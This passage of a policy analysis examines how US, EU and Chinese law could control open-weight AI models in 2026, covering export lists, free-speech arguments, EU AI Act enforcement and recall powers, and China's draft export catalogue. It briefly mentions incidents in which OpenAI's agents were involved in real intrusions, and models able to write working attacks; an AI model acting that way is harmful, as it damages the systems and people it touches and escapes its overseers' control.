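The Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not send controlled items without a licence. Adding Moonshot to the list would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but would not make it illegal for Americans to download Kimi. Treasury sanctions could forbid all dealings with the company. However, the emergency-powers law behind them protects trade in "informational materials", and a court might decide that weights qualify.

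Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a panel of government agencies had by June approved adding the firms to the list, but that the administration delayed this to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that the administration had still not listed any developer over distillation by mid-October.

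Zhou describes a narrower policy of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and competition from American open models. Congress's defence policy act for 2026 had already required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish weights. These measures affect which models Americans use but do not reduce what a criminal can download.

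Opponents of a ban on Chinese open-weight models have a strong case. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey a ban, but Alibaba runs its own hosting site, and copies circulate elsewhere. A ban would mostly stop law-abiding users, such as the security staff who used GLM-5.2 to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Just Security also argues that shutting down American open development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. A rule based on origin is also a poor safety rule, since it would ban a small, harmless Qwen model and allow a dangerous American one.

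Seventy-seven companies and organisations signed a letter against broad or premature restrictions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says the campaign went too far because developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) would drop export controls and focus instead on the firms that provide access to models, though that approach would miss private copies.

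### Whether weights are speech

A licence requirement for publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which requires official permission before publishing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. An open developer would argue that weights deserve the same protection because researchers study them to learn how models work. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court recognised Americans' right to receive publications from abroad, so the argument could also protect people who download Chinese models.

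The main reply is that people write source code line by line and others can follow it, but nobody reads weights that way, and their main use is to run the model. Courts also allow some limits on code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. Weights that help people make a pathogen would give the government a far stronger reason for such limits than film piracy did.

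Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless. In other licensing cases, courts have required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. The letter to Anthropic included neither published criteria nor a deadline. These safeguards would burden officials little in most cases and make it harder to use a licence to punish a company the government dislikes.

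### What is law in December 2026

No federal law requires permission to publish a model's weights. In its June 2026 executive order, the administration asks developers of the most capable models to let the government examine them before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that this preview is voluntary and its threshold is classified.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Exemption for published technology and software | In force |
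| Licence for exporting closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Removed on 19 November 2026, never enforced |
| Licence for access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 |
| Licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Government preview before release | In force, voluntary |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House, still pending at the end of June 2026 |
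| Ban on Chinese models for the general public | Proposed only |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House |

*AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the FRONTIER Act as a national framework of model cards, risk management and ongoing assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The Act would apply before public release, so it could reach an American open model while the developer still holds the only copy. The Kill Switch Act would face the same difficulty with downloaded copies as SB 1047's shutdown duty.

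## EU enforcement and models already downloaded, August to December 2026

Unlike American export law, EU law still applies to a model after the developer has uploaded the weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce that law since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order the provider to reduce the model's risks or take it off the market, and fine a provider that refuses. But it can give these orders only to the provider, and other people hold most copies of an open-weight model.

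### Documents and tests

The Commission can start by demanding documents and information under Article 91. For open-weight models, the most useful information is the training compute, because the weights don't reveal it and the presumption of systemic risk depends on it. DeepSeek's records, for example, could settle whether V4-Pro is over the threshold. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not answer or whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. However, an open-source developer below the systemic-risk class doesn't have to keep technical documentation, so it may truthfully reply that it has none.

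The second power, under Article 92, lets officials evaluate a model and demand access to it. They need it less for published weights than for closed models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Claude Mythos in September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By contrast, anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro in an afternoon. The power is more useful for what an open developer has not published, such as the version without refusal training or a model it so far sells only through an API.

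The Commission's best chance to prevent harm is during a paid preview, before the weights are public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 13 days before it uploaded the weights. If European customers could use the preview, the model was already on the EU market while Moonshot held the only copy, and the Commission could have asked the company to hold the weights back. It would have had to act within those 13 days, much faster than it has moved so far. It sent its first information requests three weeks after its powers took effect, and in November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of earlier incidents.

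A developer can also upload the weights with no preview. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer could dispute that by citing the Act's exclusion for pre-release research and development.

Testing also requires staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 when the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Earlier in the year, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office can appoint independent experts to run evaluations, and the European Commission (2026) expects a new European evaluation capacity to begin operating in 2027. In the ten weeks from mid-June 2026 alone, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek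 and Alibaba each published model weights that would have warranted testing.

### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with the documentation, copyright and representative duties. It can ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate.

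A provider can do little to mitigate the risks of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding. An open-weight developer's most useful commitments would be about its next model, such as testing copies that have been fine-tuned to cause harm or waiting a month between previewing the model and uploading its weights.

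A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

The limit on fines is €15 million when 3% of a company's revenue is less than that. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and 3% of that is about $3 million, so its limit is €15 million, roughly a sixth of a year's revenue. For Alibaba, 3% comes to billions. A laboratory that gives its models away and earns nothing can still be fined up to €15 million, so the Act can threaten small open developers more than their size would suggest.

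The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. These safeguards are reasonable, but by the time the process ends, the weights will have been public for months.

### What a recall could reach

When a journalist asked the Commission on 11 September 2026 about the recent incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could obey such an order by switching a model off, but an open-weight developer cannot switch off copies that others have already downloaded.

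Article 3 defines recall only for AI systems, as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of a system to its provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. None of these works well for weights. Someone who returns a file can keep a copy, only the person running a model can take it out of service, and the developer cannot disable it remotely. The definition requires a provider only to aim at the result, so it could comply by deleting its download page, publishing a warning and asking known users to stop, even if the model kept running elsewhere.

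An open-weight developer facing a recall would probably also ask for the same leeway that the EU gave open-source releases in its 2026 ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people.

| Where the copy is | Effect of a recall |
|---|---|
| The developer's own API and download pages | The developer must close them to the EU or risk a fine |
| Copies that others have uploaded to hosting sites | No direct order, but officials can press the site to delete them |
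| A European cloud company selling access to the model | No direct order, though the company would be easy to find and persuade |
| A European company's product built on the model | No direct order, though the company may take on the model's legal duties |
| A private copy, in Europe or elsewhere | None |

Hosting sites matter most in practice, because a model that is hard to find reaches fewer people. A site such as Hugging Face is not the provider of the models it stores, so Article 93 does not apply to it. Its responsibility comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves that law's liability rules unchanged, according to the text kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory. A host is liable for illegal content that users upload only if it knows about the content and fails to remove it quickly. Illegal content includes anything that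 breaks EU law, and this could arguably cover a model whose developer has defied a withdrawal order. If so, an official notice would put pressure on Hugging Face to delete the file.

In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's chatbot app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after the company had not complied with a request to remove it from German app stores. The complaint was about users' data going to China. It gave no grounds for removing the model's weights, because people who run the model themselves don't send their data to DeepSeek.

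Even a cooperative host would struggle to find every copy, because users rename models, compress them and merge them with others. If Hugging Face blocked only European visitors, those visitors could still download the models from Alibaba's hosting site or a file-sharing network.

European companies that build on a recalled model get no order either, but they might become responsible for the model if its developer responded to the Commission by excluding the EU from distribution and use. In that case, the Commission's guidelines could make a company that sells a product built on the model its legal provider, and the Commission could then fine that company directly. It is unclear whether the guidelines also cover products already on sale. Most companies would probably switch models before this is settled.

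A recall would therefore work best on companies with lawyers and customers, which are the least likely to use the model for attacks. It would not stop a criminal group from using a copy it downloaded in the model's first week, but it would reduce casual misuse and keep a flawed model from spreading through ordinary products.

### Providers with nothing in Europe

The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. They are harder to use against a provider that has no office, staff or money in the EU.

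Article 54 requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint an EU representative. The representative gives the AI Office a contact but does not have to pay the provider's fines. It must also resign if the provider breaks the rules, which leaves the Office without a contact when it needs one.

Open-source models below the systemic-risk class are exempt from the duty to appoint a representative, so the lack of one does not show a breach until the Commission has established which class the model belongs to. To establish the class, the Commission may need information from a developer that has no representative to receive the request.

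The effect of a fine also depends on whether the Commission can collect it. Alibaba has a lot to lose in Europe, including its business with Siemens. But a laboratory that only uploads model files could ignore the Commission, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce an EU fine. In a data-protection case in January 2025, DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but the weights of R1 stayed online.

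The Commission has said little in public about how it would handle such a provider. Its first information requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites. This suggests that officials want to hear from those companies first. A formal request lets the Commission fine a company that refuses to answer, but collecting the fine would still be a problem.

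### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent those requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. At least some providers have appointed a representative, since Mätzler's firm acts as one.

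The Commission has not named the recipients. Judging by their number, many seem to make models below the systemic-risk class, since the Code's drafters had expected only 5 to 15 providers in it.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had notified the Commission of an open-weight model with systemic risk, or that the Commission had listed or designated one. Someone may have notified it privately. Llama 3.1-405B is above the compute threshold, and newer models such as Mistral Large 4 may be, but without a public list outsiders can't tell which developers accept that the systemic-risk duties apply to them.

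Mistral deals with the AI Office as a signatory of the Code of Practice, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed. It is not known whether any of the four companies received an information request.

The Commission has pursued closed models first. After the summer's agent incidents, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies. This order makes sense because the incidents involved real intrusions and the companies can still change the models. It also means nobody has yet tested the Commission's enforcement powers on published weights.

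Uuk also describes an open letter in which the Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to use every enforcement step, up to removing models from the market. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. For a developer just below the threshold, such checks would matter more than a larger fine.

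Complaints could bring other cases to the Office. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build on a model can report its provider for breaking Articles 53 to 55. A company using a free Chinese model has little reason to complain. It could lose the model if the complaint succeeded, and it isn't entitled to the technical information if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

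### Models published before August 2025

Article 111 gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. This covers many of the most widely copied models, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the cutoff, so the duties have applied to it from the start.

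The extra time suits a closed model, which the developer can improve or retire before the deadline. But Meta may not have to complete its first full risk assessment of Llama 3.1-405B under the Act until three years after it published the weights. The assessment could still help companies that use the model, but it could not affect the decision to publish. The delay probably reduces safety very little, since anyone looking for a dangerous model in 2027 will have much more capable ones to choose from.

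### European trials and the cost of a ban

EU bodies are testing Chinese open-weight models that the Commission, which enforces the Act, may one day have to restrict. In October 2026 ENISA confirmed that it was testing a couple of these models, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) was including some in a wider study of American, European and Chinese systems, according to The Next Web's *EU’s cyber agency and research centre are testing Chinese AI models* (2026). The JRC runs them on its own secure computers and did not ask the developers for special access or licences. The Commission does not plan to use them in its daily work.

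These trials are not evaluations under Article 92, and an official told Politico that safety and security were not the JRC's main focus. But the trials show that EU staff can examine a Chinese model without help from anyone in Hangzhou or Beijing. ENISA and the JRC are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where energy, finance and health organisations can try AI tools against simulated networks.

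In its July plan on AI and cybersecurity, the European Commission (2026) told organisations to start using the AI already available to them, including open-source models, to find and fix security flaws. The Commission acknowledges in the plan, published by the Council of the EU, that companies outside the EU develop most frontier AI capabilities. Since Chinese companies lead in open weights, a European hospital that followed this advice might well choose a Chinese model.

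European companies use Chinese models mostly for commercial reasons. The Next Web cites a Politico report that a large German technology firm dropped Mistral for Chinese open models. Huxiu reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) finds that Chinese models run on French state computers and that European hosting companies offer them, including Mistral, which sells access to Z.ai's GLM. He asked GLM politically sensitive questions through Mistral, and 47% of its answers in English were refusals or propaganda.

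In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, which gave Europeans another reason to prefer weights they could keep. A company with its own copy doesn't depend on a foreign government or supplier, and this would also protect it from an EU recall.

Küsters, in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, grants that the Chinese models are cheap, nearly as capable as American ones and some insurance against being cut off by Washington. He still considers reliance on them dangerous in the medium term, because the choice of partner affects Europe's security. His argument supports building European alternatives, but it does not show that any particular model is dangerous enough to recall, which the Commission would have to establish.

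Officials planning a ban would also have trouble finding the users. In the United States, where Chinese open models are widespread, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found much of the use hard to track. It compared this to Huawei equipment, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked, and which later took years and billions of dollars to remove. Software is easier to replace than telephone equipment, as the German firm's move away from Mistral suggests. The cost of a ban would depend mainly on whether European companies could find another model of similar quality and price. For now, the best open alternatives are mostly Chinese too.

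## China's turn to export control over model weights, June to December 2026

Beijing is better placed than Brussels or Washington to control the weights of Chinese models, because it can act while the developer still holds the only copy. European officials would struggle to recall a Chinese model, and American export law does not cover weights that Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes from China. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The draft was open for comment until 15 November. The ministries also ordered companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, and that requirement took effect on the day of the announcement.

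### From a court roundtable to a draft catalogue

Chinese scholars had argued for several years that the state should grade open models by risk. In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on the subject. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried there that nobody can follow published weights once other people have altered them and passed them on. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers, as Cheung and Wang report:

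- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file it with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within a tightly controlled circle.

Chen's scheme was unofficial, but officials were already working on a draft. Yuyuan Tantian's *What is the "Chinese AI ban" about?*, from a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, dates the start of drafting to the first half of 2026. Two lawyers who joined the discussions, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, said officials kept adjusting some AI items as the industry developed and took up many of the companies' concerns.

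The closed-door talks about foreign access to Chinese models began in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The state planning agency, the Ministry of Commerce, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part in the talks, which covered both open and closed models. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

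While the talks went on, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights. The next day Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many observers took this as an endorsement of open weights. Graham Webster, writing in Tech Policy Press, thought they had overlooked the speech's emphasis on security. Openness was the first of Xi's four views on international AI development, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster finds the same pairing in Xi's 2014 declaration that development is the foundation of security and security the precondition of development. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed.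 In Webster's reading, Xi had restated a tension between openness and security that Beijing had yet to resolve.

Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, and Beijing did not stop it. Dean Ball of OpenAI had said after the launch that he was surprised China still allowed the release of such a capable model with open weights. Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company by legal or other means whenever it wants. That is probably right, but officials may not have measured the risk first.

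### Reasons to publish and reasons to hold back

China's economic case for open weights starts with its shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China has 5% of America's computing power and is about two years behind as a result. In 2025 America's four biggest technology firms put $350 billion or more into AI, against under $40 billion from comparable Chinese firms. China gains when developers elsewhere improve its open models at their own expense. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes the policy as using "intellectual spillover" to offset the American chip blockade, and identifies a legal advantage in the American exemption for published weights.

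Officials also have a security reason. A ministry, bank or army unit with its own copy of a model can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. At the May roundtable Gu called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". This is a good reason to give Chinese institutions the weights but a much weaker one for giving them to everyone else, since a domestic licence would serve the purpose.

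In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help poorer countries catch up in AI. Capable free models are the main thing Beijing can offer them. Zhang, a law professor, expects that countries that adopt the models will also come to accept Chinese technical standards.

The companies have their own reasons for releasing weights or keeping them closed. Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy at Z.ai, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that the company kept its flagship model closed until DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. He added that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to open its models to enter the US market. ByteDance, by contrast, keeps its Doubao models closed.

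A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights adds little danger, because few people have the hardware to run the largest models on a scale that threatens China, and the United States, which does have it, already has better models. This argument holds for threats from rival states but is weak for crime, because a hacking attempt with an open model can cost very little.

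Webster doubts that dissidents using open models will change Beijing's mind, because anyone trying to reach many people in China has to get through identity checks and surveillance, and the models have some political discipline trained into them. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a much more likely trigger. The October draft supports his view. When the ministry's spokesperson explained the AI items, the first concern she or he raised was malicious code that could hit critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, or fall into the hands of "non-state actors".

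Officials also worried about losing companies. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the firm for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's state planners prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that the deal had been cancelled. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, says the case played an important part in the new controls. The case involved no misuse of a model. Officials were concerned that technology developed in China would end up under American ownership, and much of Announcement No. 48 seems to address that concern.

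### The duty in force since 16 October

Companies must register a listed technology on the Ministry of Commerce's online platform before they export it. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that had begun but not finished on 16 October. There are four cases:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
- licensing technology from China for use abroad
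- a change that puts the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, in foreign hands
- anything else for which the ministry expressly demands registration

Open release is not named among them, but it fits the licensing case because a licence such as MIT lets people in every country use the model. At least one company has acted on that reading. MiniMax told its shareholders that it had registered the open-sourcing of its models.

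Applicants use the form to identify the exporter and recipient, the country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. These fields suit a factory licence sold to a buyer in Vietnam, but a free download is available to anyone, anywhere, at no charge. The main items that the ministries describe include no required field for test results, abilities or safeguards.

Beijing also relies on companies to decide for themselves whether they have to register, much as the Commission relies on them for compute figures. The spokesperson told exporters to judge whether their technology falls within the list, and invited them to ask if they were unsure.

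Developers may be able to avoid the registration duty because the ministries exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. A developer could upload its weights to a hosting site in China, then argue that they were already public before they reached Hugging Face. The ministries could reply that the open licence gave permission for use abroad, so registration was due before the first upload. The second reading is better, but the announcement does not settle the point. American lawyers face a similar question about whether making weights public by uploading them exempts that same upload from export control.

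### What the draft would restrict

The draft puts 14 technologies on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list, counting the items in biomedicine and solar power. Rong goes through the AI items one by one. A large model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities are among the top ten in the world

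The compute figure is the one California uses. The parameter test makes the Chinese list wider than that suggests, because it counts all of a model's parameters, including the inactive ones in a mixture-of-experts model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Suppose that Alibaba trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. Its initial training would have taken

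6 × 95 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about a fifth of the compute limit, yet the model is restricted on size. A parameter count has the merit that anyone can check it in a published file. It is also easy to stay under, and a model with 1.9 trillion parameters may be as able as one with 2.1 trillion.

The ranking test is the only one of the three that moves with the frontier. It would cover a small, very capable model trained with little compute, which the EU's fixed threshold can miss. But rankings come from testing models that people can already use, so a developer that uploads weights without a preview cannot know its model's rank beforehand. The rank can also change when a competitor releases a model. Yuyuan Tantian praises the three tests as objective figures that spare companies guesswork. This is fair for compute and parameters, but for the ranking, the ministries would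 have to name a leaderboard and a date.

Here is how the tests apply to four models, with Rong's classification of each:

| Model | Test it meets | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | None on the published version, which is already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | None on the published version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten ranking (it has 1.6 trillion parameters) | None, because the full weights are public under the MIT licence |
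| ERNIE 5.0, Baidu's closed model | More than 2 trillion parameters | Restricted, since Baidu has not published it |

The controls apply to models trained on sensitive data regardless of their size. A service model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the class most closely tied to national security, is on the prohibited list, while one trained on "important data", the next class down, is restricted.

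AI agents have separate tests. An agent technology is restricted if, for example, it can break a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them, or coordinate at least 60 agents working at once. A high-performing agent made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work is prohibited. Because the performance thresholds measure general capability, an agent that books flights reliably would meet them as easily as one that breaks into networks.

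The ministries defined "export" narrowly. The spokesperson's criterion is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export, but selling access through an API, app or website does not, and neither does a light version that runs on a user's own device. Washington, by contrast, treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's models as an export in June. Under the Chinese rule, an open-weight developer needs a licence to upload the weights but not to offer a paid preview. A company could therefore have customers worldwide for two weeks before the Ministry of Commerce had any formal role.

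### An automatic licence, and what it cannot cover

Under the draft, restricted technology needs a licence, but the spokesperson promised "automatic licences and other facilitation measures" when companies open-source AI technology, with approval more or less on submission. Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad, have chips made there, or work on joint research would get the same treatment. According to Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026), the controls do not apply to technology that developers have already open-sourced, and future open-sourcing gets the automatic licence.

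This licence almost certainly does not cover technologies on the prohibited list, which includes "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology". The spokesperson offered the licence for open-sourcing "AI technologies" in general and did not mention an exception. But Liu Hongmei told Yuyuan Tantian that companies may not export prohibited technologies at all, though they may apply for permission to export restricted ones. In the passages on biomedicine, the spokesperson also tied automatic licences to restricted technologies.

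How a model is treated then depends on which list it belongs to, and this is hard to determine for models that can hack. GLM-5.3 can already produce working attacks. On a literal reading, any general model that can write and vary malware is a technology for generating malicious code, so Z.ai could not lawfully publish a successor. But that reading would ban the next generation of open models, which the ministries say they want to encourage, and would sit badly with their promise that most AI technology could still leave the country freely.

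The more likely meaning is a tool built for the purpose. The draft already treats agents this way, moving them to the prohibited list if they are made specially or mainly for sensitive systems. A general model that happens to be good at malware would then be judged on compute, size and rank, and would get the automatic licence, even though it might be the most useful model a criminal could download. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, so the closest item is "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery", which is only restricted.

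The exclusion of public technology is a problem here too, because a model that a company published in defiance of the list would become public and so, on a literal reading, fall outside the controls. The ministries can hardly have intended this, and they could still punish the company for the upload. But third parties who passed on copies might have a fair defence.

### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. Yicai's *DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing* (2026) reported this on 22 October, citing Yuyuan Tantian. According to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), the broadcaster's message was that AI companies could continue business as usual.

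MiniMax gave more detail because its shares trade in Hong Kong. According to Yicai's *MiniMax* (2026), it told the exchange on 23 October that it had completed registration for open-sourcing "several" unnamed models and licensing them overseas. Some had recently been released and others were still to come. If any of the unreleased models were unfinished at the time, nobody could have known how dangerous they would be.

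It is less clear whether DeepSeek registered software, weights or both. The company had open-sourced its internal inference framework, the software that runs its models, on 20 October, and the draft lists computing-cluster and information-processing technologies as well as models.

The two cases suggest that the procedure is quick and that companies take it seriously. They are little evidence of how the ministries would treat an application they disliked, because both came from well-known firms in the first week, when Beijing had strong reason to reassure foreign customers.

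Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was a better test. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November, three weeks after the registration duty began. K3.1 Pro is the largest open-weight model by number of parameters, with well over 2 trillion, so Moonshot should have registered it before the upload. Gradient Flow had predicted in the summer that the first real sign of Beijing's intentions would be how the big laboratories released their next models, and by that measure little had changed.

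### Whether anyone looks for danger

Neither registration nor the automatic licence includes a safety test. Registration records who is exporting what. The automatic licence adds a formal approval, but reviewers respond almost immediately, which leaves them no time to examine a model. Even a preliminary look at Kimi K3 took the British and American institutes about a week.

Yuyuan Tantian comes close to arguing for testing. It argues that checking a model costs far less than training one, so research institutes and governments that could never build a frontier model can still examine one, and that open weights make this easier. If so, the ministries could have required an examination for the licence at modest cost, but they did not. The Cyberspace Administration tests public chatbots before launch, mostly for political content, but Announcement No. 48 does not link those tests to the licence.

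Chen's tiers from May show what dropped out on the way to the draft:

| Technology | Chen's proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Filing | Free export |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment | Export licence, automatic for open-source release |
| Core to national security | No open release, or a strictly limited one | Prohibited |

Huang Li, another scholar, had asked for a list defined by harm. She would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or that could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The part on vulnerabilities goes too far because it would cover any strong programming model, including those that defenders use to repair their own code. The part on weapons is sensible and would affect few models today. The draft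 bans the export of certain technology for handling pathogens, but none of its tests for AI models covers biology.

The ministries already have a legal basis for such a list. The principles printed with the December 2023 catalogue, which the draft would revise, allow them to ban an export to protect national security, the public interest, or people's health or safety. These grounds would cover a model that helps novices grow a pathogen. Officials would have to add an item and decide how to test for it.

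So far, Beijing has gained advance notice of releases. Before October, officials could first learn of a planned release from its launch event. Now a company that follows the rules registers a listed model with them before uploading it. Officials can then call the company, and Chinese companies tend to listen. Announcement No. 48 states no ground for rejecting a registration and no penalty for skipping one, so for now any refusal would rest on that informal pressure.

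The draft would give the ministries a formal way to refuse releases. Once a release needs a licence, they can stop a class of releases by withdrawing the automatic route or by moving an item from the restricted list to the prohibited one. They promise to adjust the catalogue continually, although their example is removing outdated technology. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow, though it is not doing so.

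Enforcement would be easiest for exports that earn money. Solar companies will need their licence to deal with banks, tax offices and customs, as the spokesperson explained, so one of these would block an unlicensed sale. A free upload involves none of them. The ministry would see the file online and could punish the developer, but by then copies would be abroad. A laboratory that trains a model in a foreign data centre might also argue that nothing left China. The registration case on foreign control covers a company whose ownership changes, and the State Council's rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, cover some moves abroad. Probably neither would apply to a model built overseas from the start.

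### How observers read the draft, and its status

The ministry presents the revision as routine. China has adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001, and officials say the changes target no country. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this with American policy, which sorted countries by how much Washington trusted them. But China would also treat some countries differently, since the spokesperson promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stressed that companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules.

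Two months before the announcement, Cheung and Wang expected tiers much like Chen's, and they were right about the overall structure. The draft has the top and bottom tiers they expected, but it requires a licence where they expected a security review. Webster's view that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control also fits what followed. An automatic licence suits an undecided government because it lets releases continue and leaves the decision open.

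The lawyers who took part in the drafting said companies now mainly want clearer operating guidance. Open developers would benefit most from knowing whether a general model can ever count as malicious-code technology. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the ministries have set no date for the final catalogue. It is unclear whether they have adopted one since comments closed. If they have not, registration remains the only Chinese duty on weights themselves, and a developer that has registered can publish without waiting for approval.

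## Three dangerous releases taken through the three sets of rules

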